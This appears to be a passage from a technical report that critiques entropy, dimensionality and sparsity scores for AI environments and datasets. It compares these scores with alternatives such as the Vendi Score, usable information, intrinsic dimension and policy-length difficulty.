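Raising gravity roughly halved the performance of trained agents and lowered the summed entropy from 20.6 to 17.6 bits. If higher entropy means a more complex environment, the harder version would count as less complex. The difference of 2.9 bits is a factor of 7.6 in the number of equally likely combinations, though Doctor and colleagues call the two values similar.

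A likely reason is that a pole under strong gravity falls sooner when the pushes are random, so the cart and pole have less time to reach a wide range of positions and speeds. In that case the entropy falls because the task is harder. The effect could also depend on how Doctor and colleagues scaled the features. If they stretched each version's data to fill all 256 bins, the entropy would depend on the shape of the distribution and not on the range of speeds.

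A competent agent would keep the pole close to upright, so the pole angles would fall into few bins and their entropy could be lower than under random play, even though the physics is the same.

### Does diversity peak at one half?

Doctor and colleagues contradict themselves about how entropy relates to diversity. They say that more variability means more complexity, which is consistent with treating higher entropy as higher diversity, as this report has so far. A few sentences later, they say that lower entropy means higher diversity, and that diversity is highest when normalised entropy is close to 0.5. They do not derive the 0.5.

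The idea resembles an older one from physics. In *A Statistical Measure of Complexity*, López-Ruiz, Mancini and Calbet (1995) reason that complexity should be zero for both a perfect crystal, which is completely ordered, and an ideal gas, which is completely disordered, because both are simple. They multiply the entropy of a system's distribution over states by the distance of that distribution from one in which all states are equally likely. The product is zero for the crystal because its entropy is zero, and for the gas because its states are all equally likely.

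In 1999, Shiner, Davison and Landsberg proposed an even simpler formula, Δ(1 − Δ), where Δ is normalised entropy. It is zero when Δ is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when Δ is 0.5. Mendes, Picoli and Curado (2026), in *Statistical complexity from fluctuations in the information content*, prefer the variance of the information that each outcome carries. This is also zero at both extremes, but they note that complexity is often expected to peak closer to order than to randomness. For a biased coin, their measure is largest when the more likely side comes up 91.7% of the time, which is a normalised entropy of 0.41. The 1995 measure peaks at 0.54. So "close to 0.5" fairly describes where these formulas peak, at least for a coin, but they have a peak because they were designed to have one.

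Applied to the framework's own examples, the rule contradicts most of what Doctor and colleagues conclude:

| Case | Normalised entropy | Δ(1 − Δ) | How Doctor and colleagues read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, equal players | 1.0 | 0 | High complexity |
| Monopoly, one player wins 50% | 0.90 | 0.09 | High complexity |
| Monopoly, one player wins 80% | 0.52 | 0.25 | High complexity |
| CartPole, two dimensions | 0.64 | 0.23 | Similar to raised gravity |
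| CartPole, raised gravity | 0.55 | 0.25 | Similar to normal gravity |
| CartPole, three dimensions, if 19 features | 0.66 | 0.23 | Much higher diversity |

By the 0.5 rule, Monopoly has no diversity when the players are equal and nearly the maximum when one player dominates. The rule also makes three-dimensional CartPole no more diverse than the two-dimensional game. It does rank raised gravity slightly above normal gravity, in line with the performance of the trained agents, but a rise from 0.23 to 0.25 is too small to predict that performance will halve. Doctor and colleagues apply the rule explicitly only to two image datasets, where they interpret both very low and very high pixel entropy as low diversity.

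Crutchfield, Feldman and Shalizi (1999), in *Comment on "Simple Measure for Complexity"*, object that a formula based only on entropy gives the same value to every system with the same entropy, however different their structures. For example, tossing a fair coin and writing down each result twice, as in 00 11 11 00, gives a sequence with half a bit of entropy per symbol, because every second symbol is predictable. A coin that lands heads 89% of the time also has half a bit per toss. Both sequences score the maximum of 0.25, but the first has a pattern that an agent can learn, while in the second an agent can learn only that heads is more common.

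*The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* (2008) measures structure separately, as excess entropy, and examines how it varies with entropy in a range of systems, so the formula does not determine the answer in advance. AI environments could be studied the same way, with some measure of difficulty in place of structure, before anyone concludes that diversity peaks in the middle.

Shiner, Davison and Landsberg replied in *Response to Comments on "Simple Measure for Complexity"* that a system may have several maximum entropies, each suited to a different question, and therefore several values of Δ. This is a reasonable defence in physics, where the question can determine which maximum applies, but it is a problem for a rule that fixes the peak at 0.5. With its usual two outcomes, the fair coin has a Δ of 1, which is as far from the peak as possible. Adding two imaginary outcomes lowers its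 Δ to 0.5, exactly at the peak.

### How different the types are

Entropy also does not depend on what the outcomes are. Researchers who study diversity often divide it into three parts: variety, the number of types; balance, how evenly items are distributed among them; and disparity, how different the types are from one another. Shannon entropy combines variety and balance, while normalised entropy measures only balance. Neither includes disparity. According to *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, most diversity indices used to leave it out.

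Two hypothetical game arenas contain 20 objects each. One is a forest with five oaks, five birches, five spruces and five pines. The other is a village with 14 oaks, two traders, two safes and two locked doors. An agent can treat all the trees in the forest alike, but in the village it must chop, trade and find keys. The forest still has the higher entropy, 2 bits against 1.36, because its object types are equally common.

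Doctor and colleagues recognise this weakness and name two remedies, averaging the distances between members of the set and counting the distinct attributes of its types. They recommend combining such measures with entropy, but they use neither remedy in their test cases.

Ecologists have dealt with the same problem for decades, since a meadow with ten species of grass is less diverse than one with ten species from different families. They usually start by converting entropy into an effective number of species, which is 2 to the power of the entropy in bits (*Measuring complexity*, 2019). The forest has 2<sup>2</sup> = 4 effective types and the village has 2<sup>1.36</sup> ≈ 2.6. Effective numbers are easier to interpret than bits because doubling the number of equally common types doubles the score.

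Hill numbers extend this to a whole family, with an order *q* that sets how much rare types count:

(Σ p<sub>i</sub><sup>q</sup>)<sup>1/(1 − q)</sup>

Order 0 counts the types, and the limit as *q* approaches 1 is the effective number from Shannon entropy. Order 2 depends mostly on the common types. The forest scores 4 at every order, while the village falls from 4 at order 0 to 2.6 at order 1 and 1.9 at order 2. But *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out that Hill numbers still ignore similarity between types and require knowing how common each type is.

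Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start instead from a table of similarities. The user supplies a function that gives 1 for two identical items and 0 for two completely different ones. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Put the similarity of every pair of the *n* items into an *n* × *n* matrix and divide it by *n*.
2. Find the eigenvalues of the matrix, which describe how much of the sample lies along each independent direction of variation. They add up to 1, like probabilities.
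3. Calculate their Shannon entropy and convert it into an effective number.

If different types have nothing in common, the score equals the ordinary effective number, so the village still scores 2.6. If any two species of tree in the forest have a similarity of 0.9, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.925 and three of 0.025. The forest's score then falls from 4 to 1.4, making it less diverse than the village.

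Average distance also ranks the village as more diverse than the forest. If distance is 1 minus similarity, two objects drawn at random (with replacement) are on average 0.075 apart in the forest and 0.48 apart in the village. Friedman and Dieng identify two weaknesses of such averages. One is that the average hardly rises once there are many types. With completely different, equally common types, it is 0.5 for two types, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight, while the Vendi Score is 2, 4 and 8.

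The other weakness is that average distance can miss correlations between features. Suppose one sample contains only red circles and blue squares, and another contains circles and squares in both colours, with each kind of object equally common within its sample. If colour and shape each count for half of the similarity, the average distance is 0.5 in both samples, but the Vendi Score is 2 for the first and 2.8 for the second. Summing the entropies of separate features, as Doctor and colleagues did for CartPole, also fails to distinguish the samples, because colour and shape each have 1 bit of entropy in both.

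But the Vendi Score depends on the similarity function. If two species of tree have a similarity of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the forest scores 2.9 and is again more diverse than the village. The average distance would still rank the village first, at 0.48 to the forest's 0.375. *Measuring diversity* (2011) describes a standard way to turn a distance *d* into a similarity, e<sup>−d</sup>, so a distance of 0.1 becomes a similarity of 0.90 and a distance of 0.7 becomes 0.50. With this formula, even the unit of distance matters, because the same two objects are less similar if their distance is in centimetres than if it is in metres.

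For game environments, the similarity function should presumably reflect how differently an agent has to act, so that an oak and a birch count as nearly the same but an oak and a locked door do not. The right function depends on the task, since an agent that has to identify trees would need one that distinguishes oaks from birches. *VendiRL* (2025) uses the Vendi Score in reinforcement learning to measure the diversity of the skills that agents learn, not of the environments.

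The available measures also give conflicting results. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 measures that operate on items represented as points in a space. It tested whether each measure moved in the right direction across series of 10,000-item datasets in which only variety, only balance or only disparity changed. Several measures outperformed the most widely used one, the average distance between pairs, on all three components. Disparity was the hardest component to capture, and real text was harder than simulated points. Graph entropy did best overall, but the datasets contained only simulated points and Wikipedia texts, so it is unknown how well it would rank collections of game states.

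## Scoring image datasets

Doctor and colleagues had to adapt their measures to score the handwritten digits in MNIST, the colour photographs in CIFAR-10 and the flower measurements in Iris, because a dataset has no moves to count.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | 9 | 11.67 | 150 × 5, with no logarithm |
| Sparsity | 0.813 | 0.237 | 0.039 to 0.209, depending on species and measurement |
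| Diversity (normalised entropy) | 0.090 | 0.925 | none |

### Multiplying instead of counting

The dimensionality score is the base-10 logarithm of a product:

log<sub>10</sub>(pixels × channels × classes × pixel values × images)

A greyscale image has one channel, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. The product for MNIST is 784 × 1 × 10 × 2 × 70,000, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>9</sup>. For CIFAR-10 it is 1,024 × 3 × 10 × 256 × 60,000, or about 4.7 × 10<sup>11</sup>. Doctor and colleagues used 2 for MNIST because they simplified every pixel to black or white. The original images have 256 shades of grey, and using 256 instead would raise MNIST's score from 9.04 to 11.15 and shrink the gap to CIFAR-10 from 2.6 points to 0.5.

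The number of possible images is the number of values per pixel raised to the power of the number of pixels, not this product, because each pixel can take any value regardless of the others. The upper bound of 3<sup>9</sup> boards for tic-tac-toe uses the same calculation, whereas the formula for images would give 9 × 3 = 27.

| Images | Score by the formula | Possible images | Base-10 logarithm |
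|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black and white | 9.04 | 2<sup>784</sup> | 236 |
| MNIST, 256 shades | 11.15 | 256<sup>784</sup> | 1,888 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.67 | 256<sup>3,072</sup> | 7,398 |

If every possible grid of pixels is counted as board positions are, even black-and-white MNIST images outnumber the positions in Go, which scores 170. The larger count is no better as a measure of complexity, because nearly all the images it includes are random speckle. No rule determines which grids of 32 by 32 pixels could be a photograph of a frog, whereas in chess one can at least try to prove that a position is legal or illegal.

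Doctor and colleagues call their score an upper bound and acknowledge that it ignores the task. It is unclear what the score bounds, since it is far below the number of possible images. The score also includes the number of images in the dataset, so doubling the dataset's size raises it by 0.3, although more training examples usually make a task easier to learn.

### Background and brightness

For MNIST, Doctor and colleagues define sparsity as the proportion of nonzero pixels, which belong to the digit, but the values they publish are the proportion of zeros. The digit 1 has the highest value, 0.9, which they attribute to its large amount of background. The average of 0.813 therefore means that a digit covers about 19% of its image.

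The score for CIFAR-10 is the Gini index, which has a median of 0.235 for the red channel, 0.237 for green and 0.26 for blue. These values are comparable with the MNIST score because the Gini index of a list of zeros and ones equals the proportion of zeros.

However, the comparison depends on how the digits are stored, which can change without making them harder to tell apart. MNIST has white digits on a black background. Storing them as black on white would lower the sparsity, the fraction of pixels that are zero, from 0.813 to 0.187, below that of CIFAR-10. Doubling the width and height of the original images with a black border would raise it to 0.95.

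The Iris scores have a similar problem, because the Gini index was calculated within each species and doesn't reflect whether the species overlap. The highest of the twelve values, 0.209, is for the petal width of the species *setosa*. These petals are about a quarter of a centimetre wide, so a difference of a millimetre is large compared with the average. The same measurement makes *setosa* trivial to identify, because its widest petal is 0.6 cm and the narrowest petal of the other two species is 1 cm.

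To measure diversity, Doctor and colleagues counted the pixels in each image at each of 256 brightness levels and calculated the normalised entropy of that distribution. The median entropy for each class ranges from 0.06 (the digit 1) to 0.1 (the digit 0) in MNIST, and from 0.892 (birds) to 0.946 (trucks) in CIFAR-10.

MNIST's values are low mostly because of the normalisation. If 10% of the pixels are white and the rest black, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and dividing by the 8-bit maximum for 256 levels gives 0.06. With 25% white pixels, the result is 0.10. These match the published values for the digits with the least and the most ink, so the calculation seems to have used images with only black and white pixels. The entropy of such images is at most 1 bit. Dividing by that maximum would raise MNIST's score from 0.09 to about 0.72 and remove most of the gap to CIFAR-10.

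Doctor and colleagues interpret both datasets as having low diversity, since neither value is close to 0.5. Under the formula Δ(1 − Δ), MNIST scores 0.08 and CIFAR-10 0.07. With the corrected normalisation, MNIST would score 0.20. Either way, the digits score as more diverse than photographs of animals and vehicles. The entropy also does not depend on where the pixels are, so a photograph of a truck would have the same score if its pixels were scrambled.

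### Shuffling the labels

Randomly shuffling the labels in CIFAR-10 shows how little these scores have to do with the task. One picture of a frog may now be labelled "truck" and another "ship". An agent can still memorise the label of each training image, but it cannot do better than one in ten on new images.

The dimensionality stays at 11.67 because the numbers of images and classes are the same, and the sparsity stays at 0.237 because the pixels are the same. The entropy is a median of the class medians, so it could change slightly, but it would remain close to 0.925. The three scores are therefore practically identical for a task that networks learn well and a task that nobody can learn.

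Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran almost this experiment to study neural networks. They replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and trained several networks without changing any of the training settings. These are the results without the usual techniques for preventing memorisation:

| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
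|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three layers of 512 units | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Memorising the random labels took only a little longer than learning the true ones. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network memorised 95.2% of the random labels. Zhang and colleagues also randomised different proportions of the CIFAR-10 labels. As the proportion increased, the error on new images rose steadily towards 90%, while scores based on pixels would have stayed the same.

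The result surprised researchers because theory had attributed the success of networks to their limited capacity to fit arbitrary data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that networks with so much capacity generalise well. The images and the network were the same in both cases, so the fall from 86% to 10% must come from the relation between images and labels. A dataset score that leaves out this relation cannot predict the fall.

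Networks trained on images with random labels still learn properties of the images themselves. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and then retrained on new ones. The first round of training sometimes helped the second and sometimes hurt it, because of what the networks had learned about the images. This doesn't fix the problem with the scores, since the task was to predict labels.

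### Information that a model can use

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure how much the inputs help a given family of models to predict the labels. The measure is a difference between two averages, in bits:

I<sub>V</sub>(X → Y) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X)

Here X is the input, Y the label and V the family of models. A model assigns a probability *p* to the correct label, and its penalty is −log<sub>2</sub> *p*. H<sub>V</sub>(Y) is the lowest average penalty that any model in V achieves without the input, and H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X) is the lowest with it. To estimate them, one trains a model on the real inputs and another on blank ones, then tests both on held-out examples.

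CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a model without access to the image should give each class a probability of 0.1, for a penalty of 3.32 bits. Suppose a network that is given the image always assigns the correct class a probability of 0.9. Its penalty is 0.15 bits, and the usable information is the difference, 3.17 bits. If the labels are shuffled, a network can do no better than assigning 0.1 to every class, so the usable information is zero.

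The estimate is reliable only if the model has not memorised its training data. A network that had memorised shuffled labels would be confidently wrong about new images, and the estimate would be negative. Ethayarajh and colleagues saw a milder form of this with true labels, where the estimates were lowest after ten rounds of training, although accuracy had dropped only slightly from its peak.

Usable information depends on the family of models, because a dataset can contain information that some models cannot use. Encrypting a text leaves all its information in place, but a model that cannot decrypt the text cannot use it. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way has a similar effect. A fully connected network can learn the rearranged images as easily as the originals, since its design does not depend on which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network loses its advantage,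 because it relies on patterns among neighbouring pixels. The usable information therefore falls for convolutional networks but not for fully connected ones, while the scores for size, sparsity and entropy don't change.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested their measure on text. In the Stanford NLI dataset, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For pairs that contradict each other, the language model BERT could use 1.31 bits of information on average. Shuffling the words lowered this only to 1.22 bits, and the second sentence alone still gave 0.59 bits. Nearly half of the usable information was therefore available without the first sentence. The people who wrote the second sentences had left clues in their choice of words, which a count of words or sentences would not have revealed.

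Applying the same calculation to single examples helped to find mislabelled ones, because the model does worse on these with the input than without it. On the Stanford dataset, largely the same examples were hard for four language models, with correlations above 0.8. On CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the correlations were only 0.40 to 0.65.

Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the measure as a standardised way to compare datasets, in which more usable information means an easier dataset. This works poorly when the datasets have different numbers of classes. If a task has two equally common classes, a perfect model reaches the maximum of 1 bit of usable information. ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow almost 10 bits, so a model with 8 usable bits would still make many mistakes, yet ImageNet would count as the easier dataset. The comparison between CoLA and the Stanford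 dataset has the same problem, because CoLA's two classes allow at most 1 bit and the Stanford dataset's three allow 1.58. It would be better to compare the remaining penalty, H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X), which is 0 bits for the perfect model and about 2 for the ImageNet model.

Usable information measures difficulty for a class of agents, whereas Doctor and colleagues wanted intrinsic scores. In *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, Bae and Jeong (2026) offer a measure that uses the labels but requires no trained model. For each image, they find the 22 most similar images in a set of 512 and check how many have a different label. They average the proportion of mismatches over neighbourhoods of 1 to 22 images, then divide it by the proportion expected if the labels were random. The score is close to 0 when similar images nearly always share a label, and 1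 on average when labels are random.

They tried this on MNIST with a simplified task, deciding whether a digit is odd or even, and flipped up to half of the labels at random. If 10% of neighbours originally had a different label, flipping 5% of all labels would raise the mismatches to 17.6% and the score from 0.2 to 0.35. Flipping a quarter would raise the mismatches to 40% and the score to 0.8, and flipping half would raise the score to 1.

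Bae and Jeong then examined how many weight settings near those of a trained network would also work well. The more mixed the labels were, the more sharply the number of good settings fell close to the trained network. This connects the score to an aspect of learning, though not directly to accuracy.

The score also depends on whether pixel similarity between images is relevant to the task. Suppose the label is whether an image has an even number of white pixels. Adding or removing one white pixel changes the label, so similar images would be as likely to have different labels as the same one. The score would then be about 1, the same as for random labels, even though one line of code can apply the rule without error.

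### How many dimensions the images fill

Images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests. If only the angle changes between photographs of a cup on a turntable, a single number describes each picture, even though it may have thousands of pixels. A dataset's intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to describe each image in it. It plays the same role as the exponent *d* for CartPole.

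Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between similar images. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours within it. On a surface, it multiplies the number by four, and in *d* dimensions by 2<sup>d</sup>. With many dimensions, most neighbours are therefore at nearly the same distance. If T<sub>j</sub> is the distance to the *j*-th nearest neighbour, the estimate around one image is

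d = 1 / (average of ln(T<sub>k</sub>/T<sub>j</sub>) for *j* from 1 to *k* − 1)

For example, with *k* = 3, suppose the third neighbour is 1.2 times as far away as the first and 1.1 times as far as the second. The logarithms are 0.182 and 0.095, their average is 0.139, and the estimate is about 7 dimensions. Pope and colleagues combined such estimates over each dataset, using from 3 to 20 neighbours:

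| Dataset | Intrinsic dimension | Best accuracy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 to 13 | 99.84% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 9 to 19 | 99.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11 to 23 | 93.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 to 26 | 99.37% |
| ImageNet | 26 to 43 | 88.55% |

"The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning" tests whether dimension affects learning, using an image generator with 128 inputs. Holding some of the inputs constant limited how many ways the pictures could vary. The generator produced pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles, with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs, and a network was trained to tell the breeds apart. The network needed more training images to reach a given accuracy when more inputs were free.

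They then kept the number of inputs at 128 and changed only the size of the pictures, from 16 by 16 to 256 by 256 pixels. This had little or no effect on the number of training images needed. The same change would have raised the dimensionality score of Doctor and colleagues by 2.4 points, almost as much as the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10.

On real images, too, the number of training examples needed mostly followed the intrinsic dimension, although the order sometimes changed when there were few examples. This is better evidence than exists for any of the scores in the framework. But the estimates themselves are uncertain. When Pope and colleagues added noise with 2,560 independent dimensions to CIFAR-10, the estimates rose only to between 136 and 197. Other estimators also gave very different results:

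| Estimator | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above, with five neighbours | 11 | 21 | 18 | 14 |
| GeoMLE | 25 | 96 | 93 | 21 |
| TwoNN | 15 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Distances through a neighbour graph | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |

TwoNN ranks MNIST as the most complex of the four datasets. Pope and colleagues preferred their own estimator because it came closest to the expected value on generated images of basenjis with ten free inputs. This is a sensible check, but the estimator gave values below ten for images of some other subjects, such as coffee.

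Intrinsic dimension also fails the shuffling test, because it is calculated without labels. This shows in the first table, where CIFAR-100 has a lower dimension than CIFAR-10 but was harder to classify. Both contain small colour photographs, but CIFAR-100 divides them into 100 classes instead of ten.

### Compression and learnable structure

Researchers still use measures that do not require labels. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) joins all the images in a dataset into one PNG file and uses the compression ratio as a complexity score. MNIST is among the simplest datasets, and photographs of food are among the most complex. Compression improves on the entropy of brightness levels because it is sensitive to how pixels are arranged. But random noise hardly compresses, so it would rank as more complex than any photograph.

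In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) separate two things that make data hard to compress. One is content that an observer with limited computing power cannot predict, such as noise. The other is structure that such an observer can learn, which they call epiplexity. A rough measure of epiplexity is how much a network learns from the data, calculated as the area between its prediction error curve during training and the curve's final level. A plain colour gradient has little epiplexity because there is hardly anything to learn, and scrambled pixels have little because the error stays high. Photographs of animals have more than either.

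Epiplexity is therefore low for both order and noise, and it does not need a peak set in advance, as entropy does under the 0.5 rule. However, the score depends on the observer's computing power, so Doctor and colleagues would class it as extrinsic. Finzi and colleagues designed it to be independent of any particular task, and warn that it does not guarantee good results on a specific one. Shuffling the labels would not change a score calculated from the images alone. If the network had to predict the labels of new images, shuffling would remove the part of the score that comes from learning the labels.

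Another approach is to calculate many measures and fit a formula that predicts accuracy from them. *Meta-Learning for Classifier Selection in Image Datasets* (2026) surveys candidate measures, including several kinds of entropy, the balance of classes, and the number of leaves and branches in a decision tree trained on the data. Shuffling the labels can make this tree much larger. In the Iris dataset, one split on petal width separates *setosa* from the other species, but a tree would need many more branches to fit the same flowers if their labels were shuffled. A fitted formula can combine measures that are weak individually, but fitting it to image datasets gives no reason to expect the same weights to work for a game.

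### How long people need to look

Image difficulty can also be measured by testing people. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, define an image's difficulty as the shortest viewing time at which at least half of the participants recognise the object in it. They took 2,500 images from ImageNet and 2,500 from ObjectNet, a test set of household objects that people photographed at home. They used the same 50 classes from both datasets and cropped each image around the object.

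Each image appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A patterned image then replaced it to interrupt visual processing. With no time limit, participants chose from the 50 class names, so a random guess was right 2% of the time. Seven people saw each image at each duration, and no one was meant to see the same image twice. After removing faulty images, Mayo and colleagues had 200,382 judgments on 4,771 images.

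Seven people per duration is a small sample for rating a single image. If 40% of all people would recognise an image at a given duration, there is a 29% chance that at least four of the seven will, which is enough for the image to count as recognised. Such errors matter less for the distribution over thousands of images. Home monitors also introduced error, because some displayed the shortest flashes for about twice as long as intended. In a laboratory check with 12 people and 200 images, accuracy was half the online figure at 17 milliseconds and nearly 100% when people had 10 seconds to look.

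Most images in both datasets were easy, and these accounted for almost 90% of models' measured performance. Most models were less accurate on images that people needed longer to recognise, while people in the laboratory recognised even those almost perfectly when they had enough time. Networks also learned the difficult images later in training, and smaller alterations to these images were enough to fool them. But three such measurements from a network, taken together, correctly predicted whether an image needed a short, medium or long viewing time in only 47.7% of cases.

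Viewing time passes the shuffling test, because people who correctly see a frog would be marked wrong if its label were shuffled to "truck". But it still measures difficulty for human eyes. If the pixels of every image were rearranged in the same way, people would recognise nothing, but a fully connected network could learn the images as well as before. Mayo and colleagues did not test MNIST or CIFAR-10, but they estimate that measuring another dataset would cost a few hundred dollars.

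Difficulty measures based on models and those based on people can give different results for whole datasets. ObjectNet is considerably harder than ImageNet by model-based measures, but the viewing times that people needed were distributed almost identically in both.

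## Complexity as the size of the smallest agent that succeeds

Nim with sixty piles of matches has billions of times as many positions as Go, but a few lines of instructions are enough to play it perfectly. A score that reflects this has to depend on what a player needs to know rather than on the number of positions. Several researchers have therefore proposed that a task is as complex as the simplest policy that succeeds at it. In principle, this measure works for games, control problems and datasets, because a policy for any of them is a program with a length.

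### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program prints them. The complexity of the results of two million coin tosses is almost certainly about two million bits, because with no pattern to exploit, the program has to contain the results themselves. A policy written as a program is also a string, and its minimum description length is the length of the shortest program that behaves in the same way.

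No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Suppose one existed and was 10,000 bits long. A slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. That program would be little more than 10,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print. Researchers can find an upper limit on a string's complexity by compressing it, but in general they can't prove that no shorter description exists. For example, ordinary compression software can't detect the pattern in the first million digits of π, although a short program can print them.

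The length also depends on the programming language. If an interpreter for language B takes up 1,000 bits in language A, then any program in B also runs in A for an extra 1,000 bits:

K<sub>A</sub>(x) ≤ K<sub>B</sub>(x) + 1,000

The same is true in the other direction, with a different constant. A constant of this size doesn't change which of two policies is shorter when they are 50,000 and 80,000 bits long, but it can when they are 40 and 60 bits long. Good policies for simple environments such as Nim are short enough for this to matter.

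### The complexity of the environment or of the solution

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, applied Kolmogorov complexity to environments. They defined the intelligence of an agent π as a weighted sum of its expected rewards V in every environment μ that a computer can simulate:

intelligence of π = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

Each extra bit in the description of an environment halves its weight, so an environment of 10 bits counts 2<sup>90</sup> times as much as one of 100 bits. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. The choice of language also has a greater effect here, because a language that adds 1,000 bits to an environment's description divides its weight by 2<sup>1,000</sup>. According to *Ethical Artificial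 Intelligence* (2014), one can pick any environment and find a language in which an agent's result there determines its whole score to any desired precision.

The formula is also impossible to calculate. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes finding a computable replacement for Kolmogorov complexity as the key challenge. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoided calculating it by using randomly drawn programs as environments. Pereyda and Holder object that random draws rarely produce complex environments.

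A complex environment can have a trivial solution, which is a more basic problem for comparing tasks. In *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, Hernández-Orallo describes an environment that shows the agent a patternless sequence of zeros and ones and rewards it for repeating each digit. Describing the environment takes as many bits as the sequence is long, but "copy what you see" is a perfect policy. Similarly, the policy "do anything" is enough in the corridor with 190 flickering lamps.

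If computing time is not counted, a simple environment cannot require a complex policy for the best result. A program that contains a full description of the environment could simulate every possible policy and pick the best, so the simplest best policy is never much longer than that description. Hernández-Orallo proves this, but calls it a very loose upper bound.

Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, traces the confusion between task and solution to an earlier test of his, the C-test. It asks people or machines to continue series of letters such as "a, d, g, j", where the answer is "m". The rule that generates the series is also the rule that solves it, so the two have the same complexity. In an interactive task they can differ, and he argues that difficulty should depend on the solution:

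difficulty of μ = min { L(π) : expected score of π in μ ≥ 1 − ε }

The difficulty of a task is the length L(π) of the shortest policy π that scores at least 1 − ε on average, where scores range from 0 to 1 and ε is a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, the policy must average at least 0.9.

Under this definition, an agent cannot succeed at a task whose difficulty is greater than the length of its program. If an 80-bit program succeeds at a task, the task's difficulty is at most 80 bits. The complexity of the environment does not limit agents in this way, since the agent that copies what it sees succeeds however long the sequence is.

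If only program length counted, perfect chess would be rated easy, because a program that searches every line of play is short. Levin's Kt, a variant of Kolmogorov complexity, adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of computing steps to the program's length, so each doubling of the running time adds one bit. Searching the 10<sup>120</sup> lines of play that Shannon estimated would add about 399 bits. Hernández-Orallo considers tasks of up to 200 bits more than enough for testing real agents. Counting time removes the ceiling on difficulty, however, because a short program can succeed at a very difficult task by running for long enough.

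The C-test used Kt, and in preliminary experiments people did worse on series with higher Kt values. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues apply related ideas about compression and prediction to current AI models in *SuperARC*.

### Four rules that all fit in eight bits

Hernández-Orallo tried out policy-based difficulty in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, using elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, a rule determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 rules, so eight bits can specify any of them, and description length hardly distinguishes one environment from another.

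An agent moves along the row, influences the cells and collects rewards. Hernández-Orallo generated 1,900 random programs of up to 20 instructions and ran each for 300 steps under four of the rules. He then estimated how many programs one would have to try, with a weighting by complexity, for an even chance of finding a good enough one. The base-2 logarithm of that number is the difficulty. He repeated this with 9,500 programs:

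| Rule | Best result, 1,900 programs | Best result, 9,500 programs | Within 25% of the best, 1,900 programs | Within 25% of the best, 9,500 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 4.88 | 5.44 | 3.55 | 3.68 |
| 122 | 8.01 | 8.73 | 7.38 | 7.55 |
| 164 | 8.81 | 10.54 | 8.34 | 9.39 |
| 110 | 8.90 | 12.42 | 3.10 | 8.87 |

Rule 164 is harder for agents than rules 184 and 122 in every column, although two earlier studies of the patterns these rules produce both ranked it the simplest of the four.

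Rule 110 shows how unstable such estimates can be. In a sample of 1,900 programs, it is the hardest rule if only the best result counts, but the easiest if a result within 25% of the best is enough. In a sample of 9,500, it is no longer the easiest, because the larger sample contained a better program, which raised the standard. The complexity of the simplest best program also rose, from 7 to 15. Hernández-Orallo concludes that this number is not robust and prefers estimates with some tolerance, although the estimate with a 25% tolerance also rose, from 3.10 to 8.87.

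### All performance levels at once

The required level of performance can change what a task tests. In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), Hernández-Orallo describes a task in which an agent compares the numbers of dots in two panels. The dots vary in size, so darkness alone is an unreliable guide. But a program that only checks whether 100 random points in each panel are black, without counting dots, scores 0.87. The score falls to 0.75 with ten points per panel and 0.58 with one. Many studies treat 80% as success, and an agent can reach that threshold with a crude check of darkness, without the counting required for a perfect score.

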